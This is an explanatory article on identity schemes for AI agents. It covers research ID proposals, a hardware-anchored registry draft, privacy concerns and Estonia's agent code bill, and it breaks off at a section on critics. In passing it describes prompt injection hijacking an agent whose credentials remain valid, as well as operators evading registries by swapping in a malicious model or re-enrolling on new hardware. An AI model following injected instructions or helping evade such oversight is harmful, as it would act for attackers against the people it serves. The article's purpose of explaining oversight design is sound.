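# Registering, Monitoring and Sanctioning AI Agents as a Governed Population

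## What registering, monitoring and sanctioning AI agents means

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages, buying goods or running code. For example, an agent can buy a plane ticket, whereas a chatbot can only describe the flights. Now that agents spend money and fill in forms, some governments, researchers and companies want to govern them much as states govern people, vehicles and firms, by giving each agent an identity, monitoring what it does and penalising someone when it does wrong. It is an open question whether governing individual agents this way helps or hinders oversight of the companies that build the underlying models.

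The case for such schemes starts from the difficulty of finding out, after an agent causes harm, which system acted and under whose authority. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted this difficulty in a November update, which said it was too early to tell whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale. Most of the government plans date from the months since. In Singapore, a member of parliament, Tin Pei Ling, proposed a registry in November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026), the minister Jasmin Lau replied that confidence in agents depends on knowing who the agent is, what it may do and who is accountable for it. Lau supported the aim but left open whether to create a national registry.

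### One flight booking

Flight booking is a recurring example in this debate. Liina Vahtras, Estonia's economy minister, says agents need state regulation because a user looking for cheap flights may hand over credit card details to one, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), the digital identity specialist Heather Flanagan imagines a more complicated request, in which someone tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a set price and gets the traveller to a job interview without the current employer finding out.

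That traveller is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The deployer is whoever sets the agent up and runs it, in this example a travel start-up that wrote the agent's standing instructions and connected it to airline websites and a payment service. If the traveller had installed the agent on a home laptop, the traveller would be both principal and deployer. The developer is the company or group that trained the model. An instance is one running copy of the agent, and it is an instance that visits the airline's site. The start-up may have ten thousand instances running that afternoon, and this one may launch another agent, called a sub-agent, to compare fares.

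| Party | What it knows | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The reasons for the trip, the budget, the limits | Which sub-agents ran, and what they read on the way |
| Deployer | The customer's account and instructions, the log of actions | How training shaped the model's behaviour |
| Developer | How it trained and tested the model; the text of the session, if it hosts the model itself | Who the traveller is; anything at all, if the deployer runs a downloaded copy |
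| Airline | The passenger's name, the payment, the request | Whether a person or a program is clicking, and what limits the principal set |

The instance has most of the story in its working memory for a few minutes, and then it ends.

Suppose the agent overspends. The principal remembers saying 300 euros, the deployer has a log, and the airline has a valid payment and no reason to refund it. Someone has to combine this information to decide who bears the loss, and doing so also exposes the medical condition and the job hunt. Flanagan points out that nobody in the transaction needs all of that information, and worries that identifiers meant to establish trust in an agent will let services follow its user from one context to the next. Any scheme that can reliably assign blame carries this privacy risk, so it matters who can combine the information and when.

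People often use the word "identity" for three different checks. Identification is a claim about who is there. The instance presents an agent ID, which others can look up and which names it as an agent of the start-up. Authentication tests that claim, for instance when the airline verifies a digital signature against a key the start-up has published. Authorisation establishes what the agent is allowed to do. The agent might show a delegation credential, a signed statement from the principal that allows one economy ticket, under 300 euros, before Friday.

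An agent that passes one check may still fail the others. An airline can know exactly which software is calling without knowing whether the purchase is allowed, and it can confirm the permission without learning who gave it. Passing all three checks doesn't guarantee good conduct either. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and products, found that every current mechanism authenticates the container, such as a token or certificate, but doesn't examine the content, which includes the model, its instructions and its next step. In an attack known as prompt injection, for example, a fare-comparison site could hide text that the model takes for an instruction. The agent would then start working for the attacker, while its signature and permission both remained valid.

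### The three functions

Registering an agent means entering it in a record, the agent register, that links its ID to a person or organisation answerable for it. The verified link is called the binding, and without it the register would only list IDs. Whoever designs a register must also decide what gets an ID. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model, the configured agent, and the individual process running on a particular machine. They treat delegated authority as a further layer that any of these can carry. An entry for the model covers every deployer who uses it, so it can't identify any one of them, while an entry for each process would mean recording thousands of starts and stops an hour for one busy travel service. The configured agent lies between the two, but its entry can soon go out of date because its operator can change the instructions, tools and credentials.

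Monitoring means watching what registered agents do, through deployers' logs, receipts from the services they use, or queries by an authority. A survey by the software vendor Gravitee, cited by Otsuka and colleagues, found that organisations monitor or secure only 47.1% of their deployed agents on average. More monitoring can reduce privacy. Cryptography can conceal what a credential contains, but a record remains of who checked it and when, and enough of these records can reveal patterns of behaviour. Audit logs need to link events across agents and over time to be useful, but privacy depends on keeping those events separate. The survey found no framework that manages both.

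Sanctioning covers suspending an agent's ID, blocking the agent from a service, fining its deployer or making someone pay compensation. A penalty has to fall on someone who stands to lose by it, and lawyers disagree about who that should be. *How to Count AIs* (2026) distinguishes a "thin" identity, which traces an agent to an accountable human, from a "thick" one, which picks out agents with stable, coherent goals so that the law can give incentives to the agents themselves. It argues that thin identity will solve only a small share of the problems, because a principal cannot always foresee or control what an agent does. That may prove right for very autonomous systems, but thick identity needs a stable subject, and an operator can change today's agents in a minute. An operator also loses almost nothing by deleting a sanctioned instance and registering again under a new agent ID, whereas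 a penalty on the person behind the ID is harder to avoid.

### Four borrowed models

Proposals for agents borrow from older systems, and each of those rests on facts about the world that software may not share.

Civil registration relies on each person having one body, which is born once, dies once and stays recognisable in between. Fingerprints and faces connect the entry to the person. Nothing comparable connects an entry to an agent, because anyone with access can copy a model file or a key, and no cryptographic test can tell the copies apart. An operator can also pause an agent for six months and restart it on a newer model, or merge the memories of two agents, and a civil register has no entry for either event. The comparison with civil registration is still popular. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) uses "digital birth certificate" for what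 Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, wants agents to have. Press reports interpreted Estonia's plan for agent codes similarly, but Ilves (2026) objected in *Built for Delegation* that the plan only extends the country's system of delegated authority to software and creates no legal personhood.

Vehicle number plates establish less but protect privacy better. A plate identifies the car and its registered keeper, who may not be the driver. Any passer-by can read it, but only the police and a few others can look up the keeper's name. Similarly, an airline could see an agent's number while an authority holds the record linking that number to a name. But number plates work because a car can be in only one place at a time and roads are public. Two cars with the same plate indicate a forgery, whereas a thousand instances of an agent may share an ID in normal use.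 A car without plates also stands out, but an undeclared agent, one that presents no ID, may not. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, warns that some agents work inside the customer's own browser or app, where they look to the service like an ordinary logged-in customer.

Company registers are a closer model than civil registers, because a company has no body either. Registration creates the company, and the law then attaches officers, an address and assets to the entry. Company law also handles mergers routinely, which civil registers aren't designed to do, and the merged firm takes over the debts of the old ones. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a similar plan for agents by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would add its function, its responsible deployer,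 the data it may use and how autonomous it is, with legal protections as an incentive to register. The model is weaker on debts, because creditors can pursue a company's assets, but an agent has none unless someone funds it. Company registration already works badly for shell companies, which cost little to create and hold few assets, and an agent costs even less to create.

Know-your-customer rules require a bank to establish who a customer is before opening an account, and to monitor the account afterwards. Under the equivalent know-your-agent (KYA) checks, a business or public service examines an agent's operator and permissions before letting the agent act. This approach assumes that whoever passed the check is the one who acts later, and that transactions run through a point someone controls. Delegation weakens both assumptions. Otsuka and colleagues note that once a service has approved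 agent A, KYA does not constrain agent B when A hands over part of the job. Existing protocols can handle a single hand-over, but by the third or fourth, no deployed protocol can prove which human authorised which action.

Copying therefore does the most damage to models that attach identity to the registered thing itself, and less to those that attach it to a person or firm with an address and a bank account. AsiaOne quotes Lau as saying, "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us." So the link between an agent and a responsible person or firm probably matters more than the agent's ID number, and a scheme with excellent IDs but weak checks on who applies for them would accomplish little.

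### How many there are to govern

The best-known figure on scale, repeated in the *AI Identity* survey of April 2026, is that enterprises have 144 non-human identities for each human one. A non-human identity is any account or credential that a program uses to log in, such as one used by a backup script or an office chat bot. The ratio comes from Entro Security, which sells protection for machine credentials. Cabra, in *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl*, explains that Entro analysed more than 27 million such identities in the first half of 2025, and that the data reflect its own customers. Some of these identities belong to AI agents, but the share is not stated. Not all of them do, since 7.5% of the machine identities in cloud systems were between five and ten years old and so predate anything now sold as an agent.

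SC Media's *Non-human identities vastly outpace human accounts by 144:1* reports that the ratio of non-human identities to human accounts rose 56% in a year, from 92:1 to 144:1. Entro reports that non-human identities grew 44%, so part of the rise in the ratio presumably reflects fewer human accounts or a different mix of customers.

The *AI Identity* survey also reports, again from Gravitee, that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities of their own. Another 45.6% run agents on shared API keys, which work like passwords for programs, and the rest let agents use credentials that belong to people. If an agent using a shared key or a person's credentials makes a bad purchase, the log shows the key or the employee, not the agent. Other surveys also find that organisations have trouble identifying agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly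 Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) puts the share that cannot clearly tell the two apart at 68%. A separate Cloud Security Alliance survey, with 418 responses, found unknown agents in 82% of enterprises. Token Security, which sells tools for controlling agents, paid for that survey and helped write the questions. Companies that sell such tools have reason to find the problem widespread, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, if a state ordered every deployer to register its agents tomorrow, many firms would not have a list of them.

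### Agents or developers, and who keeps the register

Agent-level oversight means rules and enforcement aimed at individual agents and those who run them. Developer-level oversight targets the companies that build the models. The overspent flight could call for either. The start-up may have forgotten to set a spending cap, in which case the register identifies the responsible party. Or the model may tend to disregard budgets, in which case the same thing is happening to the customers of every deployer that uses it, and suspending one agent's ID won't fix the model. Developer-level oversight has limits too, because testing at the developer would not reveal that one customer is using a well-behaved model for ticket fraud.

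The two can support each other. If register entries name the underlying model, complaints about many unrelated agents may turn out to concern the same model. The two can also conflict, because a register that names the deployer as the answerable party makes it easier for the developer to shift blame to the deployer. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats the European Union's registration duty for providers of high-risk AI systems as a first step towards registering agents. That duty covers a narrow class of systems and is aimed more at developers, since it falls on the provider regardless of who uses the system.

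Much also depends on which public body keeps the records, since each brings its own reasons for looking at them.

- **Police.** Vietnam's bill on electronic identification is a model for what this could look like. Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Nhằm xử lý triệt để tài khoản ảo, lừa đảo trực tuyến* (2026) describes a move from identifying people to identifying everything, including vehicles, goods, connected devices and digital assets. The minister of public security, who heads the police, defended the bill in the National Assembly. According to An ninh Thủ đô's *Bộ trưởng Bộ Công an giải trình làm rõ* (2026), the minister said that it limits data collection, requires consent and does not synchronise the content of transactions.
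- **Intelligence services.** Cossa's office is paying for an identity service for the US government's own systems. The purpose is to decide which agents may touch which data, and redress for the public does not come into it.
- **Cybersecurity agencies.** Singapore's has drafted guidance under which each organisation would keep its own registry of trusted agents, as Otsuka and colleagues report.
- **Economy ministries.** Estonia's economy minister is the public advocate of its agent code, which would let authorities check on whose behalf an agent is acting.
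- **Market regulators.** China's State Administration for Market Regulation oversees national standards, and the country's first standard for connecting agents provides for "digital ID cards", according to Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*. Cutting costs for businesses is among its stated aims.

Singapore has so far divided the work among several agencies. Its financial regulator is developing a system to verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through. Its media and technology regulator is exploring whether the internet's domain name system could identify agents. Its government technology agency is building an internal registry that records which officer is responsible for each agent a public body deploys.

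## The research proposal to give AI agents IDs

The idea of giving each agent an ID that others can check comes largely from three papers by Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and changing groups of co-authors. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) addresses a lack of information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. It proposes agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to gain this information, which it calls "visibility". *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published five months later, works out the identifiers in detail. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) places IDs within a wider set of shared systems. It compares training a model to behave with teaching people to drive, and compares shared systems such as IDs with traffic lights and speed cameras.

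*IDs for AI Systems* recommends limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents move money or contact people. Under its proposal, agents without IDs could keep using services, perhaps at a slower rate. None of the three papers proposes that governments require IDs everywhere.

### What an ID carries

The proposal attaches an ID to an instance, which Chan and colleagues treat as roughly one chat session, with one initial user and one interaction history. They chose this unit because two instances of the same model can behave differently. One may have unusual instructions, or an attacker may have hijacked it, and a warning about it shouldn't count against the other. Existing credentials are too coarse to identify an instance. An access token, for example, identifies a customer or device to one service but doesn't follow the agent to the next.

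The ID has two parts, an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string made of a code for the system and a code for the instance. The attributes are any other information a reader of the ID might need. For a first version, the paper suggests a system card (the developer's account of what the system is and how it performed in tests), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or were created by it.

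Those family links matter most in the paper's example of a phone scam. Someone tells an agent to make scam calls, and it starts several sub-agents through different deployers. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the call record. After victims complain, police follow the links back to the original agent and use a warrant to get the deployer's record of the account. Chan and colleagues concede that police could probably trace the calls through internet addresses, so the IDs would mainly save time. A scammer could also choose a deployer that issues no IDs, or run the agents at home.

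Deployers would issue the IDs, because they start the instances and can see their inputs and outputs. For people who run their own agents, the paper suggests a free automated issuer modelled on Let's Encrypt, the non-profit that gives websites their security certificates, but leaves the details open.

Different readers would see different parts of the ID. An airline might see the system card and incident history, while only a public authority could see the traveller's name. The airline would also need to know that nobody altered the ID in transit, that it came from the issuer it names, and that it belongs to the instance presenting it. Encrypted connections guard against alteration, and a digital signature confirms the issuer. Confirming the instance is harder because an attacker can attach a genuine ID to a different agent, so the paper suggests tying each output to the ID cryptographically.

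The airline must still trust the issuer, a serious problem that the paper leaves aside. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. A 2009 study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. Honest issuers can also let information become outdated. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card.

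### How IDs, monitoring and logs fit together

An ID only labels an agent, so someone also has to monitor or record what the agent does to prevent or investigate harm. In real-time monitoring, software run by the deployer or a service checks actions as they happen and can pause them. Chan and colleagues think this suits clear rules, such as spending caps and forbidden tools, because the software has to decide immediately. Activity logs help people investigate harm afterwards and can reveal harms that build up slowly.

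In the flight example, monitoring could pause a 450-euro purchase until the traveller confirms it, much as a bank holds a suspicious card payment. If the payment went through anyway, an investigator could use the ID on the airline's record to find the deployer's log and check whether the traveller had raised the limit or the agent had ignored it. IDs also help when no single agent looks suspicious. Several pricing agents might each behave normally while their prices rise together, and a monitor can only spot this if it can tell which agents took part.

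Monitoring and logging affect privacy differently. A monitor can check an action without keeping a record of it, and by 2024 some cloud companies offered business customers abuse monitoring without stored logs. A log becomes more useful as it gets longer and more detailed. To catch delayed harms, a deployer might have to keep an agent's logs long after it has stopped running and combine them with the logs of the agent that replaced it.

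### Binding an ID to a person

The link between an agent and a person doesn't have to be public. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the person's name and release it when someone has a legal claim, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, built a prototype that shows what a strict version involves. They wanted to fix a weakness in ordinary digital signatures, which is that anyone who steals an agent's signing key can run a different program and sign as that agent. Their method relies on hashes and zero-knowledge proofs. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The process runs as follows:

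1. The owner's device scans the owner's face and stores a template of it, a list of 128 numbers, in the agent's configuration.
2. An approved institution checks that the owner is a real person. The owner then proves this on a public blockchain without giving a name, and receives a user ID.
3. The owner's computer builds the agent ID from a hash of the agent's program, a hash of its configuration, the user ID and a readable name. It records the result on the blockchain.
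4. When the agent has to authenticate itself, the device scans the face again. If *v* is the new scan and *w* the stored template, the match succeeds when (*v* · *w*) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*w*‖) reaches a set threshold. A zero-knowledge proof confirms the match without revealing either scan.
5. Another proof confirms that the hash of the agent's current configuration equals the one on the blockchain.
6. Each step of the task then produces a proof that the registered program ran, that outside data came from the server it appears to come from, and that the previous step's proof was valid.
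7. The other party checks the latest proof, along with a delegation credential signed with the owner's key.

On a computer with an Apple M1 chip, the face proof took 15 seconds to produce, the configuration proof 31 seconds, and each step of the task about 38 to 40 seconds. Checking any of them took less than a tenth of a second. At that speed, an agent that needs thirty steps to book a flight would spend about twenty minutes producing proofs, so the method currently suits a few high-value transactions better than everyday errands. The face scan is also an obstacle when the owner isn't in front of a camera, such as when an agent is waiting for fares to drop at three in the morning.

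In the prototype, the language model runs on a remote server. The proof establishes that a reply came from that server and that the agent's program handled it as written, but not which model wrote the reply or whether the reply was sensible. A prompt injection on a genuine website would still pass every check.

### Why a hash of the weights identifies only a release

Using a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, as the agent's ID would be simpler, but it would not distinguish one agent from another built on the same model. Everyone who downloads the same release gets the same hash, so the travel start-up's ten thousand instances would share it with every rival that uses that model. The start-up could also rewrite the agent's instructions or connect it to a bank account without changing the hash. A little extra training would change the hash completely, even if the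 agent behaved much as before.

A hash of the weights can therefore help to trace a faulty release, but it can't show which agent bought the ticket.

A hash in a register also doesn't prove that the registered model is the one running. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) describe an operator who registers an acceptable model, builds a good reputation and then secretly swaps in a malicious one. Their October 2026 design therefore combines the model's fingerprint with a record of its behaviour over time, a set of cryptographic keys, and a time-limited delegation that ties the agent's actions to a person.

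The behaviour record might reveal a swap. It is less useful for telling apart two honest copies that act alike, and an agent's behaviour can also change because its owner gives it a new job. Keys can distinguish copies if each copy has its own key and nobody duplicates it. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can copy models at almost no cost and register valid identities for them, and their design leaves out special security hardware so that it can run on ordinary machines. The design therefore relies heavily on the delegation from a person.

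The ID in *Binding Agent ID* is more specific than a model hash because it includes the configuration and the owner. But if the owner runs two copies with the same program, settings and name, both have the same ID.

### The internet draft for an agent registry

Hardware is one way to stop people from copying keys, and *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a global registry built on it. Christopher Drake works at 1id.com, a company that already registers agents and sells them readable names. The April 2026 version is an Internet-Draft, a working document that Drake submitted as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. The IETF has not adopted it.

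Drake copied the structure of the domain name system. A governance authority would set the rules, registry operators would keep the master databases, and competing registrars would enrol agents, much as GoDaddy sells web addresses while Verisign keeps the list of those ending in .com. Each ID would be tied to a security chip, found in many computers, that holds a secret key the owner can't extract. To enrol an agent, the registrar would send a challenge that only that chip can answer, and ask the registry whether the chip already supports another ID. Within one registry, a chip could support only one ID, and would stay tied to it even after the agent was retired. Anyone who wanted to re-register an agent or create many fake ones would therefore need new hardware.

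The strength of this barrier depends on which of five trust tiers an agent falls into.

| Tier | What holds the key | What a thousand IDs would take |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A security chip in a computer | A thousand computers |
| Portable | A smart card or USB security key | A thousand cards or keys |
| Enclave | A protected area of a processor | Possibly one device, since its owner can often create more keys |
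| Virtual | A security chip simulated in software | Little effort for whoever runs the cloud system |
| Declared | Ordinary software | Almost nothing |

Software-only agents belong in the declared tier. They give no hardware evidence and start with the least trust, though they can build a reputation over time. Each service would decide which tiers to accept, so a bank might require hardware evidence while a chat site admits every agent. Drake recommends that registrars allow no more than 20 software-only enrolments an hour from one internet address. That still permits 480 a day from each address, and an attacker can use many addresses.

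Hardware anchoring makes IDs scarce, but it doesn't connect them to anyone. In the April draft, a human operator and a contact address are both optional. Drake calls the registry "a birth certificate office, not a police department" and leaves monitoring and penalties to others. The October 2026 version removes operators' contact details from the central record, although registrars may hold them separately. It gives nobody the power to revoke or suspend an ID, though a service could turn away an agent that misbehaves. It also replaces the several registries with a single global one, because a chip could otherwise get a second ID from another registry.

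One ID per chip probably suits robots and laptops better than data centres, where a server with one security chip may run a thousand instances for different customers.

Drake reported just over 20 test identities in April, all in 1id.com's own trial. Other proposals are at a similarly early stage. A draft under discussion in the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group defines a card where agents that sign their web requests can publish their identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. The card resembles the agent cards Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024. A competing registry format, AREG, appeared among the IETF's drafts in August 2026.

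The *International AI Safety Report* judged in November 2025 that it was too early to tell whether such schemes work at scale, and a handful of drafts and prototypes gives little reason to revise that judgement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, describes infrastructure for agents as increasingly important but less mature in detecting and remedying harm. Network effects add to the difficulty, since an ID is useful only if the services an agent visits can recognise it.

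### Forks, clones and merges

Chan and colleagues would let the booking agent keep its ID if the traveller paused it on Monday and restarted it on Wednesday, because what happened on Monday may still affect how it behaves. If the traveller splits the session in two, so that one branch looks for flights and the other for trains, each branch gets its own ID, linked to the original session, because the branches can develop differently. If two travellers combine their agents into one that plans a shared trip, the combined agent gets a new ID linked to both originals, which may still be running.

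These rules work only if the deployer notices the copying. A user can paste an old conversation into a new session, or use software on their own computer to combine agents from two deployers. A deployer could look for similarities across all of a user's sessions, but Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and would reserve it for high-stakes uses.

Drake's system handles copies more simply. The copy that controls the enrolled chip keeps the ID, and any other copy has to enrol separately. But this ties the ID to the hardware rather than the software. An operator could move a misbehaving agent to a new machine and enrol it there with a clean record. The operator could also install a different agent on the old machine and let it use any good reputation its predecessor had.

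Copying an agent can also copy its permissions. Suppose the traveller's agent holds a delegation credential for one ticket under 300 euros, and someone duplicates the agent before it buys. Both copies hold a valid credential, so each could buy a ticket from a different airline. The chain of proofs in *Binding Agent ID* doesn't prevent this by itself, because an operator could extend the same history separately for each copy and produce valid proofs for both. An outside party, such as a payment company, has to record that the credential has been used.

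Links between IDs help show where a copy came from, but they don't determine who is responsible for it. The most workable rule is probably to hold whoever controls a copy responsible. A person who starts copies, or allows an agent to start them, would answer for all of them, regardless of which one kept the original ID. Someone who steals or downloads a copy would answer for what that copy does next. Merged agents are harder, because neither traveller fully controls the agent that plans the shared trip. Its operator is the obvious first candidate, although Chan and colleagues allow for several parties to share responsibility, such as an employee who uses an agent, the manager who reviews its actions and the company that employs them both. Any such rule works only if an agent stays bound to a person each time it is copied, and a registry that records only chips can't ensure that.

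### The surveillance objection

The main objection to agent IDs is that they could become a tool for mass surveillance of the people behind the agents. Chan and his co-authors raise this objection themselves, warning that as agents take over people's errands, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. If an agent books a clinic appointment, contacts a trade union and orders a political book, its deployer can see all three actions in one place. Agents are therefore easier to watch than people, whose records had to be assembled from several organisations.

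IDs could also let services track a user from one service to another, as Flanagan feared, much as cookies do across websites. Chan and colleagues expect pressure to attach more information to IDs over time, and worry that services might rank users and unfairly refuse some of them. A government could force a deployer to reveal who is behind an ID, or a thief could steal the database. Less anonymity could deter whistleblowers. Opting out might be unrealistic if most services come to favour agents with IDs.

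One reply is to collect less data. The 2024 papers propose matching the amount collected to the risk, so an agent trading large sums would face more scrutiny than one comparing train times. They also suggest that business use may need visibility more than personal use does. Drake's April draft requires registrars to delete, within 24 hours, most records of when an agent obtained its login tokens, and registrars never learn what the agent did with them. This offers real protection against the registrar, but the airline and the deployer keep their own records. Collecting less would also remove the long-lasting logs that would help to catch delayed harms.

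Chan and colleagues also propose limits on who may query the records. Researchers and regulators would get statistics or anonymised records where those are enough. An investigator who wants a name would have to show a compelling need, get approval from an independent adjudicator, or both. Such rules can restrain honest officials and leave evidence against dishonest ones, but they are weaker against a government that can change the rules or choose the adjudicator. This matters for state schemes such as Estonia's and China's agent codes, where the government would keep the records and would likely read them too.

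Pseudonymous credentials rely less on good behaviour by officials. An agent could prove that a real person stands behind it, or that it belongs to a certain trust tier, without revealing a name or even its usual ID. Drake wants a permanent ID so that an agent's reputation follows it, but anything that lets services recognise a bad agent later also lets them recognise a law-abiding user's agent. *Binding Agent ID* keeps the owner's name off the blockchain, but the owner's account there lists every agent bound to it, so anyone who connects the account to a name can identify all of that person's agents. An agent could prevent this by using a new pseudonym with every service, but then its reputation, good or bad, would no longer follow it.

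Authorities might also identify people only after something has gone wrong. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to do this without a universal register. An authority places a distinctive marker in text that the suspect agent will read, and the company hosting the agent searches its records for the marker to find the account. Simple markers worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them, and markers based on meaning held up in tests where attackers rephrased or filtered the text. Most users would never have to show an ID. But the method requires the company to have searchable records of what its customers' agents read, and it offers little help with someone who runs a downloaded model at home.

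These replies do much to stop an airline from profiling its customers, and they could limit the damage from a stolen database if the names are stored separately from the IDs. A government that can demand both sets of records would still pose a risk. Requiring IDs only for consequential actions, such as large payments, would reduce that risk more than any rule about access, because there would be fewer records to demand. However, an agent could then do a good deal of smaller-scale harm before anyone could reliably trace it.

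## Estonia's agent code

Connecting an agent to a person was the hardest problem for the research proposals, and Estonia already has much of what is needed to do it. The state gives every resident a personal identification code and a digital identity, which people use with a card or phone to log in to public services and sign documents. The country's planned agent code would build on this by letting people register software that acts for them.

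### From announcement to bill

Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed the idea in a post on X on 16 June 2026, reproduced in ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). The proposal came from Eesti.ai, an advisory board he had set up. In a statement the next day, *Prime Minister Michal* (2026), the Estonian Government promised "digital identities" for agents acting on behalf of people, companies or organisations. Owners would be able to limit an agent to, for example, viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment or spending up to a fixed sum.

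The limits were meant to keep agents from needing their owners' full access. Today, anyone who wants an AI assistant to deal with the state has to let it use their own login, which opens everything they can open themselves. ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs* calls this a borrowed copy of the owner's full access. Gizmodo's *Estonia Is Giving AI Agents ‘Personal Identification Codes’* quotes Michal as wanting agents to have "limited, controllable, and auditable authorizations" instead. Gizmodo also expected the codes to help track what agents do across the internet. A register can't do that by itself, because it records who owns a code, not what the agent does.

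The draft law followed in the autumn, sponsored by Liina Vahtras, the economy minister, who used to run e-Residency, which gives foreigners an Estonian digital identity. Other public bodies had 12 days to comment. On 19 October, Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026) reported that practitioners, state bodies and lawyers had already criticised the draft, that the other ministries were keeping quiet, and that Vahtras wanted it passed faster.

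No ministry approved the draft by the deadline, according to Daily Baltic. The only government body that did was the State Chancellery, which supports the prime minister and had published the June statement through its communications unit. The plan had little active support outside the offices that had launched it, though the ministries that missed the 12-day deadline hadn't necessarily rejected the draft.

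The cabinet approved the bill anyway on 12 November. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the bill would amend the Public Information Act and let people register a unique agent code. This approval is the latest step the press has reported. The bill must still pass three readings in the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, so the details could change.

### What a public service would see

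Estonia's ID card has one PIN for logging in and another for creating signatures, which have the same legal force as signatures on paper. A taxpayer who wants an agent to look through last year's income records, but not to sign anything, can therefore log in, let the agent take over the browser, and keep the second PIN secret. The agent can still read everything the login gives access to and press any button that doesn't require a signature, and the tax office's log shows only that the taxpayer was logged in.

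Under the bill, the taxpayer would first register an agent code. A shared register would link the code to the taxpayer, so authorities could check whom an agent was acting for. The agent would presumably present its code when it connected to the tax office, which would look it up and record that software had viewed the file. This fits the bill's aim, which Äripäev's *Valitsus kiitis heaks kriitikat pälvinud AI-agentide agendikoodi loomise* (2026) describes as distinguishing a person's own acts from an agent's and making the agent's acts secure, checkable and attributable to a particular person.

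| Who is looking at the file | What the tax office sees | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The taxpayer | The taxpayer's login | Either the taxpayer or an undeclared agent is there |
| An agent using the taxpayer's login | The taxpayer's login | Either the taxpayer or an undeclared agent is there |
| An agent using its own code | The code and, through the register, the taxpayer's name | Software is acting for the taxpayer, if the tax office can confirm that the code belongs to whatever presented it |

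The first two rows are identical because registration appears to be voluntary. Daily Baltic and Teige both say the bill lets people register agents, and neither mentions a duty to do so. A code can therefore show a service that it is dealing with an agent, but without a code the service could be dealing with a human or an unregistered agent. The bill would achieve its first aim only for agents that people choose to register, unless services can detect the others or give people a reason to register them.

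The tax office also can't tell from the code that an agent may view data but not sign. The taxpayer's permission has to be recorded separately, either in the register or in a signed credential that the agent carries, and the tax office's software has to enforce it. Such limits were the main selling point of the June plan. Daily Baltic's account of the October draft describes a link between a code and a person but doesn't mention limits.

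Another project may supply the missing part. Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), which runs much of the country's shared digital infrastructure, is preparing rules and technical foundations for public services that deal with agents. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* lists the project's main tasks as verifying an agent's authority, defining who is responsible and making actions traceable. If that work succeeds, the agent code could be the simple part of a larger system in which the register identifies the agent and other software checks its permissions. If the code arrives first, services will know whose agent they are dealing with before they have a common way to check what it may do.

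Daily Baltic refers to "authorities" without saying which ones could query the register, which makes a considerable difference to privacy. The tax office already knows the taxpayer, so it would learn only that software was involved. An official who could search the whole register would learn who uses an agent, and could combine the codes with services' logs to see what each person delegates. This is the surveillance risk that Chan and colleagues described. Residents can already check online which public bodies have looked up their records in many Estonian databases. Extending this partial safeguard to the agent register would at least leave evidence of improper searches.

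### Why each person gets only one agent

The government originally planned to let individuals and companies register agents, and to allow several for each person. By late October it had reduced this to one agent per individual. According to Daily Baltic, it intends to assess how the system works before considering further steps.

The smaller version is much easier to build. An individual can grant powers over their own affairs, but a company acts through directors and employees with different powers, so a register of company agents would have to establish who was entitled to appoint them. If each person could have several agents, the register would also have to tell them apart. The research proposals show that this is difficult because people can copy, merge and update software at will.

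But the smaller version does not yet cover companies, so it leaves out a lot of the work that Michal described in June, such as compiling reports and preparing declarations, much of which happens in offices. An accountancy firm whose agent files returns for two hundred clients could not register that agent as its own, and each client's single code would presumably have to cover it. Euronews' *Estonia creates AI ‘ID codes’ to govern autonomous agents* (2026) had presented the codes as a way for companies and individuals to automate work without handing over all their data.

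Allowing each person only one code also makes it harder to keep permissions narrow. Suppose the taxpayer in Tartu uses one agent for tax and another for medical appointments. Either both agents would have to share the code, or one would have to use the taxpayer's own login, a practice the plan was meant to end. If they shared the code and the permissions were attached to it, the tax agent could read medical records.

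The bill also would not help in Vahtras's own example, in which a user gives an agent credit card details to buy a cheap flight. A foreign airline has no obvious reason to query an Estonian register, and a registered code does not protect a card number that the user has already entered. The bill would be more useful for Estonia's own public services, which share a common system for exchanging data and already rely on state-issued identities.

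### The critics and the minister's replies

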